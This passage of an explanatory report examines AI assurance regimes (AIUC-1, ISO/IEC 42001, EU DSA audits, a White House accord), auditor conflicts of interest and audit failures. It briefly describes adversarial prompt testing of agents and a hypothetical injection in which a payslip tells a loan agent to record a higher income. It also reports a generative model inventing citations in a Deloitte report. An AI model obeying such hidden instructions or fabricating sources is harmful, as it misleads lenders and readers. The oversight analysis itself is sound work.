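- **The supplier's controls:** a licensed accountant examines these for SOC 2. An auditor accredited by AIUC also collects evidence for AIUC-1 and writes a report.
- **The agent's behaviour:** AIUC runs the technical tests itself and issues the certificate.
- **Timing:** the AIUC-1 audit is annual, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

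This account of AIUC-1 comes from Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, which predates the deal with the AICPA. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, adds that the auditor reviews the agent's code, settings and logs. The agent then receives thousands of adversarial prompts, which are written to make it misbehave. The auditor does not have to be an accountant, since BSI, the British standards body, also sells the audit of operational controls.

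A customer whose supplier completes both parts can therefore see an accountant's opinion on controls and a certificate for the agent. Zeltser advises customers to ask for the latest quarterly results as well, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. They should also check which agent, model version and connected tools the audit covered. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what to submit. Suppliers can meet some requirements on safety and social harm with documents alone.

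KPMG (2026) announced that one of its own products, the agent aIQ Capture, had earned the certificate after more than 900 tests, including attempts to make it invent facts or obey hidden instructions. The announcement does not give the number of failures. Even if there were none in 900 tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.33%. If the tests were split evenly among six kinds of failure, the bound for each kind would be about 2%. Both bounds assume that the tests resemble normal use, but adversarial prompts are deliberately harder.

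AIUC-1 would suit the loan tool better if the bank added an agent that chats with applicants, reads their payslips and fills in the form. The original tool reads figures such as income and debt, so an attacker has little opportunity to use an adversarial prompt. With the agent added, an applicant could hide an instruction in a payslip telling the agent to record a higher income. AIUC's tests might catch that weakness, but they would not show how often the tool rejects qualified applicants over 65.

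### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI, including who is responsible for it and how the organisation deals with risks and corrects problems. Certification involves a two-stage audit. The certificate lasts three years, with annual follow-up audits that take about a third as long as the initial audit, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

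The certificate gives information about the organisation that a SOC 2 report on a single service may lack. The bank might learn, for example, that its supplier has a process for investigating complaints of bias and fixing their causes. EY's *How to build trust and confidence in technology through assurance reporting* recommends ISO certification as a complement to SOC reports. But Sensiba, which sells both certifications, agrees with Brown that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not a test of the AI itself.

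Together, the products would leave the bank and its investors with this picture:

| Product | What a reader could learn | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report on the supplier | Whether controls over access and model changes worked during the period | Whether the tool's decisions are right or fair |
| AIUC-1 certificate for an agent | That the agent met AIUC's requirements, including technical tests | The error rate for real applicants |
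| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the supplier | That the supplier has a system for managing AI | Whether this tool works |
| Assurance on the bank's own controls | Whether loan officers reviewed rejections as required | How many mistakes they caught, unless the criteria cover this |
| Advisory test of the tool | The error rate, in total and by group | Everything, for investors, if the bank does not share the results |

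The bank could fill most of these gaps by commissioning reasonable assurance on the error rate itself, with a limit for each age group. ISAE 3000 allows this, but the firms' announcements include no example of it.

### Audits of large platforms in the EU

The Digital Services Act audits that Brown cited are a legal precedent for reasonable assurance on how companies run their algorithms. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. For each legal duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The company must publish the report but may remove confidential details.

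Some of these duties concern recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see. A platform must explain the main factors behind its recommendations and offer at least one version of the system that does not rely on profiling the user. An auditor can check both fairly easily by reading the explanation and testing that version. A positive conclusion would mean that the platform had met these duties, but its recommendations could still be harmful.

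The law also requires platforms to assess and reduce wider risks to society, including risks from the design of their recommender systems. The shortage of criteria that Brown described matters most here, because an auditor has to decide what counts as enough. EY's paper places the act among frameworks that cover governance and control processes, in contrast to New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which covers outcomes.

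The New York law requires an independent auditor to calculate how often a tool selects people of different races, ethnicities and sexes. In the earlier example, with approval rates of 80% and 60%, the same method would put the second group's rate at 75% of the first's. Another auditor can easily repeat the calculation. However, the law sets no minimum ratio, so an audit can reveal a large gap without the tool failing.

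### The White House accord

In the United States, six companies have promised outside audits of their most advanced AI, though no law requires these audits. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The two-page accord calls for four layers of checks, which closely match the checks on a listed company's accounts.

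| Layer in the accord | Counterpart in financial reporting |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use | Controls over the accounts |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Internal audit |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | The external auditor |
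| An independent board committee that receives reports from all of them | The audit committee |

In the third layer, the external auditor assesses only the controls under the accord. In a financial audit, the external auditor gives an opinion on the accounts and, at larger US listed companies, a separate opinion on the controls. A developer's monitoring could run on every model as planned and still miss a dangerous ability that nobody had designed it to detect.

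The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published a set in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

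This order is awkward for accountants, who normally need suitable criteria before accepting an engagement, because the companies can hire their auditors a month before their own standards are due. The auditors could use that month to challenge weak drafts, or they could end up bound by whatever the companies write. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which might eventually make their audits comparable.

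The published commitments do not name any auditors, specify a level of assurance, set a date for finishing the audits or require the results to be published. EY is already advising boards on the accord, in Smith, Link and colleagues (2026), *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*. But under the wording "auditor or evaluator", a company could also hire a specialist in testing AI models that has never audited accounts. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements, so a company could miss the December deadline without breaking any law.

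## Conflicts of interest and the record of audit failures

Critics of the accounting firms make two claims. The first is that auditors have a reason to be lenient because the companies they audit choose and pay them. The second is that the firms often fall short when they audit accounts, their core work, so they may do no better with AI. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an auditor may miss a fraud despite being honest or ignore it despite being skilled.

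### How a client can bias its auditor

Suppose the bank hires an accounting firm to give an opinion on its loan tool. If the bank provides a fifth of the firm's income, the firm could lose that income by writing a critical report, a problem known as fee dependence. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields typically set the warning level at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from one client. A single $2 million audit would put a specialist AI tester with revenue of $10 million above both levels. The same audit would be a tiny share of a Big Four firm's fees, although the partner in charge may still depend on that client for promotion.

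Outside firms also face the self-review threat, for example if a firm audits the loan officers' review that it helped the bank design. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls such dual roles "a serious case of conflict of interest".

Auditors can also have a financial stake in a client or do business with it. US rules forbid many such ties, but breaches still occur. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, published KPMG's own count of possible breaches in *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026). Over 12 months, KPMG found 19 involving 17 clients, about 2% of its listed-company audits. Seven were investments in audit clients and three were business relationships. By KPMG's own assessment, none had impaired its objectivity.

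### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after using partnerships to keep debt and losses out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services. According to the Powers report, an investigation by a committee of Enron's board, Andersen charged $5.7 million for advice on the partnerships. Andersen's auditors therefore had to judge arrangements on which their own firm had advised.

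The $52 million that Enron paid Andersen was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, so it would not have exceeded a 10% limit on fees from one client. But Enron was one of the largest clients of Andersen's Houston office, which ran the audit. Even if a ban on consulting had removed the self-review threat, Andersen would still have had $25 million a year in audit fees to lose.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the PCAOB and barred auditors from providing certain services to the listed companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial systems and outsourced internal audit. It also made the board's audit committee, instead of management, responsible for hiring the auditor, though the company still pays the auditor's fees.

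### Independence rules for AI assurance

Accountants reply that their ethics codes already deal with these conflicts and also cover voluntary work on AI. This is largely true. ISAE 3000 requires practitioners to follow the international ethics code for accountants or rules at least as demanding, and the AICPA's code requires independence in attestation engagements.

However, the limits on consulting are narrower than for an audit of accounts. Under the AICPA's code, they depend mainly on whether the consulting relates to what the firm is giving an opinion on. A firm that designed the loan officers' review could not give an opinion on it, but a firm that earned millions redesigning the bank's payroll system could. The exception is a firm that also audited the bank's accounts, which would fall under the Sarbanes-Oxley bans. The codes therefore protect well against firms reviewing their own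 work, but less well against firms depending on a client's fees.

### The firms' own stake in AI

*Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025) reports that the Big Four want AI assurance to become a new source of income, as assurance on sustainability reports did. They also make money from AI itself. KPMG announced a $2 billion investment in an alliance with Microsoft in 2023, and PwC became the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024. Suppose PwC sold the bank the ChatGPT licences behind its payslip-reading agent and later gave an opinion on the agent. If the auditors found that the model misread payslips, they would be criticising a product their own firm sells.

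When KPMG announced the AIUC-1 certificate for its own agent, it said it would also join the consortium that helps to shape the standard. AIUC's co-founder described the arrangement as "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship". KPMG would have a conflict of interest if it started auditing other companies against AIUC-1, because it would be applying a standard that it had helped to write and that it relies on to market its own agent. Getting its own product tested is not a conflict, and KPMG is only one member of a consortium of more than 250 security leaders.

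AIUC also has mixed incentives, because it both certifies AI agents and sells insurance for them. It loses money if an agent it insures fails, which is a reason to be strict, but it also wants more companies to buy certificates.

Excluding the accounting firms would not remove these conflicts. Kissin reports that AI developers provide most AI assurance in the UK, so the alternative to a paid outsider may be a developer assessing its own product.

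### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on motive comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of different rules, covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new rules and left 240 under the old ones.

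| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid, on average about 24,000 rupees | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

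Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on better auditors joining the scheme. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

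Gujarat already had safeguards like those that accountants cite. Audit teams needed specific degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. These rules did little good while plants chose their auditors and hardly anyone checked the readings.

The size of the effect does not carry over to AI. An audit in Gujarat could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them. A large accounting firm has much more to lose from a false report. Duflo and colleagues also changed the auditors' assignment, pay and checking at the same time, so they could not say how much each contributed to the improvement. They warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

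The method would suit some AI audits better than others. A banking regulator could assign a tester to the loan tool, pay the tester from a levy on banks and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. Repeating tests would be easier than in Gujarat because a saved version of the tool stays the same between visits, while a factory's emissions change. But the regulator would first need an agreed measure of error and a limit on it. It would be hard to reward auditors for accuracy when they judge whether a bank's oversight of AI is adequate, because their opinion can't be checked against a measurement.

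### Wirecard and the missing money

People who claim that auditors fail at their core task often cite the German payments company Wirecard. EY approved its accounts for about a decade. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash in trustee accounts in Asia probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency within days.

Auditors normally check a cash balance by asking the bank directly. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY had not done this with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of Wirecard's cash, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed and other public-interest companies for two years.

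EY could have made this check without any special knowledge of payment technology. An auditor of the loan tool would make a similar mistake by accepting the developer's spreadsheet of test results without ever running the tool.

### What US inspectors found

One scandal does not show how often audits fail. Inspections give a broader picture, and the latest US results, from August 2026, show a sharp improvement. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies:

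| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Deficient audits in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 6 of 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 8 of 64 |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% | 20 of 256 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 10 of 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 9 of 27 |

A deficiency here means the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence for it, though the accounts may still have been right. Inspectors did not classify any of KPMG's eight deficient audits as having an incorrect opinion, but they often cannot tell whether an opinion is incorrect, because they see the auditor's files and not the company's books.

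The percentages do not describe all of a firm's audits either. At KPMG, inspectors chose 48 of the 64 audits for their risk, 12 at random and four for special topics. All eight deficient audits were among the 48 chosen for risk. The clean result on the 12 random audits is only weak reassurance because, by the formula in the first section, it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

Several of KPMG's failures involved skills that an AI audit would need. At one financial company, an internal team reviewed the risk ratings on the company's commercial loans. KPMG tested this control but did not consider that the team had not finished the year's planned reviews. At another client, KPMG tested the approval of changes to an IT system but did not evaluate how staff made sure the changes had been properly tested. A governance audit of the loan tool would rely on both kinds of check.

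*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog, doubts the improvement. It calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a Big Four rate of 14% to 17%, not 8%. It notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. It also finds it odd that the dates of the four reports span nine weeks, because the previous year's reports all had the same date. The author suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings after firms objected, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

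The post puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the improvement could reflect softer inspectors or an easier selection of audits rather than better audits. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. In October, PCAOB staff reported continued improvement across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). That report is consistent with better audits, but it comes from the regulator whose inspectors may have become softer.

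### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In 2025 Deloitte refunded part of the roughly A$440,000 (US$290,000) that Australia's employment department had paid for a report reviewing an automated system for penalising welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

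This was consulting work, so it is weak evidence about the quality of Deloitte's financial audits. But it shows that the firm's controls over its own use of AI failed at a basic step, since anyone who looked up the references would have found the errors. A bank considering Deloitte for AI assurance could reasonably ask what the firm has changed.

### Licences, inspection and liability

The profession answers doubts about its competence by pointing out that accountants need licences, face inspection and can be sued. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, says in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that falling deficiency rates show firms are fixing the problems inspectors find. It also says inspection findings are not meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm. However, several of the profession's safeguards are weaker or absent when an accountant gives voluntary assurance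 on AI.

| Safeguard | Audit of a US-listed company's accounts | Voluntary AI assurance by US accountants | AI assessment by other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence rules | Yes | Yes | Only if a contract or accreditation scheme sets them |
| Limits on consulting for the client | A list of banned services | Mainly consulting on the subject matter | Only if a contract or accreditation scheme sets them |
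| Licence | Yes | Yes | No general requirement |
| Outside inspection | PCAOB, with public reports | Peer review by another accounting firm | Depends on accreditation |
| Liability | To the client, and to investors under securities law | Mainly to the client; other readers may struggle to sue | Mainly to the client |

The gap in inspection matters most. The PCAOB oversees audits of public companies and of brokers and dealers (PCAOB, 2026), so the improvement in its inspection results is not direct evidence about AI assurance work. In peer review, the firm under review usually chooses the reviewer.

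Liability seems to make firms careful. Pragasen Morgan, EY's UK technology risk leader, told Kissin in 2025 that no Big Four firm was ready to give complete assurance on an AI model, partly because of what a firm might owe if the product failed. Fear of liability may also explain why firms prefer to give opinions on controls.

### Critics of AI audits

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu applied the argument about motive to AI in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). They warn that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it lends credibility to a harmful system and may delay regulation. They propose specifying who conducts the audit, what the audit covers, why it is done and what standards apply. The bank would be audit-washing if it advertised a clean report on its loan officers' review as proof that its lending was fair.

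*Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three co-authors, goes further and proposes legal protection and access for auditors who have no contract with the company, such as academics and journalists, along with an oversight board and accreditation for auditors. These outsiders don't depend on the company's fees, but without a legal right of access they can test only what the company makes available to the public. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), which Raji also co-wrote, calls the field "muddled and imprecise" and finds that only some audits lead to accountability.

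Newer work repeats these complaints about independence. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that industry-led standards and audits lack credibility and can undermine better efforts. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems built from several components, found that most of the audits had no external, independent auditor. More than half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role. But over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so these findings mainly describe research on auditing, not the audits companies buy.

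Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, has criticised the White House accord on similar grounds. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that the accord does not define independence, specify who is qualified or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Two AI developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent quality review. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from rules that exclude less qualified competitors, but she describes the accord's omissions accurately.

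Some critics would still allow accountants to audit AI. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) draw on financial auditing to argue for mandatory AI audits by professional auditors, with established standards and government oversight.

### Proposed remedies

Accreditation would settle who is qualified, and an accreditor could expel auditors who do poor work. It is fairly easy to set up, but the auditors who failed in Gujarat were also certified. Accreditation also does not change who chooses or pays the auditor.

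Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit body, and its standards would need government approval. It could rerun an auditor's tests of the loan tool and publish the differences. This would address both competence and motive, because auditors would know that someone might check their work. But as the dispute over the 2025 inspections shows, if politicians can replace the body's board and cut its budget, outsiders may not know whether good inspection results reflect good audits.

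Changing who pays auditors is the most direct way to address their motive for leniency. Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources of funding, including insurers, a regulator-run pool, an industry levy and business customers. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention but do not recommend a model, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. Two of the paper's authors work at AIUC, which would benefit if insurers paid for audits.

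A pool alone would not be enough if the bank could still choose the auditor, because auditors with a reputation for leniency would continue to win work. Having a regulator assign auditors would prevent this, and it was part of the package that worked in Gujarat. Assignment is harder in AI, where few people can test the most advanced models and a random draw might pick a team without the right skills. A regulator could instead draw from a short list of accredited specialists.

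Brundage and colleagues wanted progress before the end of 2026, while the market was still small, on alternatives to companies paying their own auditors. The White House accord gives the six AI companies until the same date to hire their own auditors.
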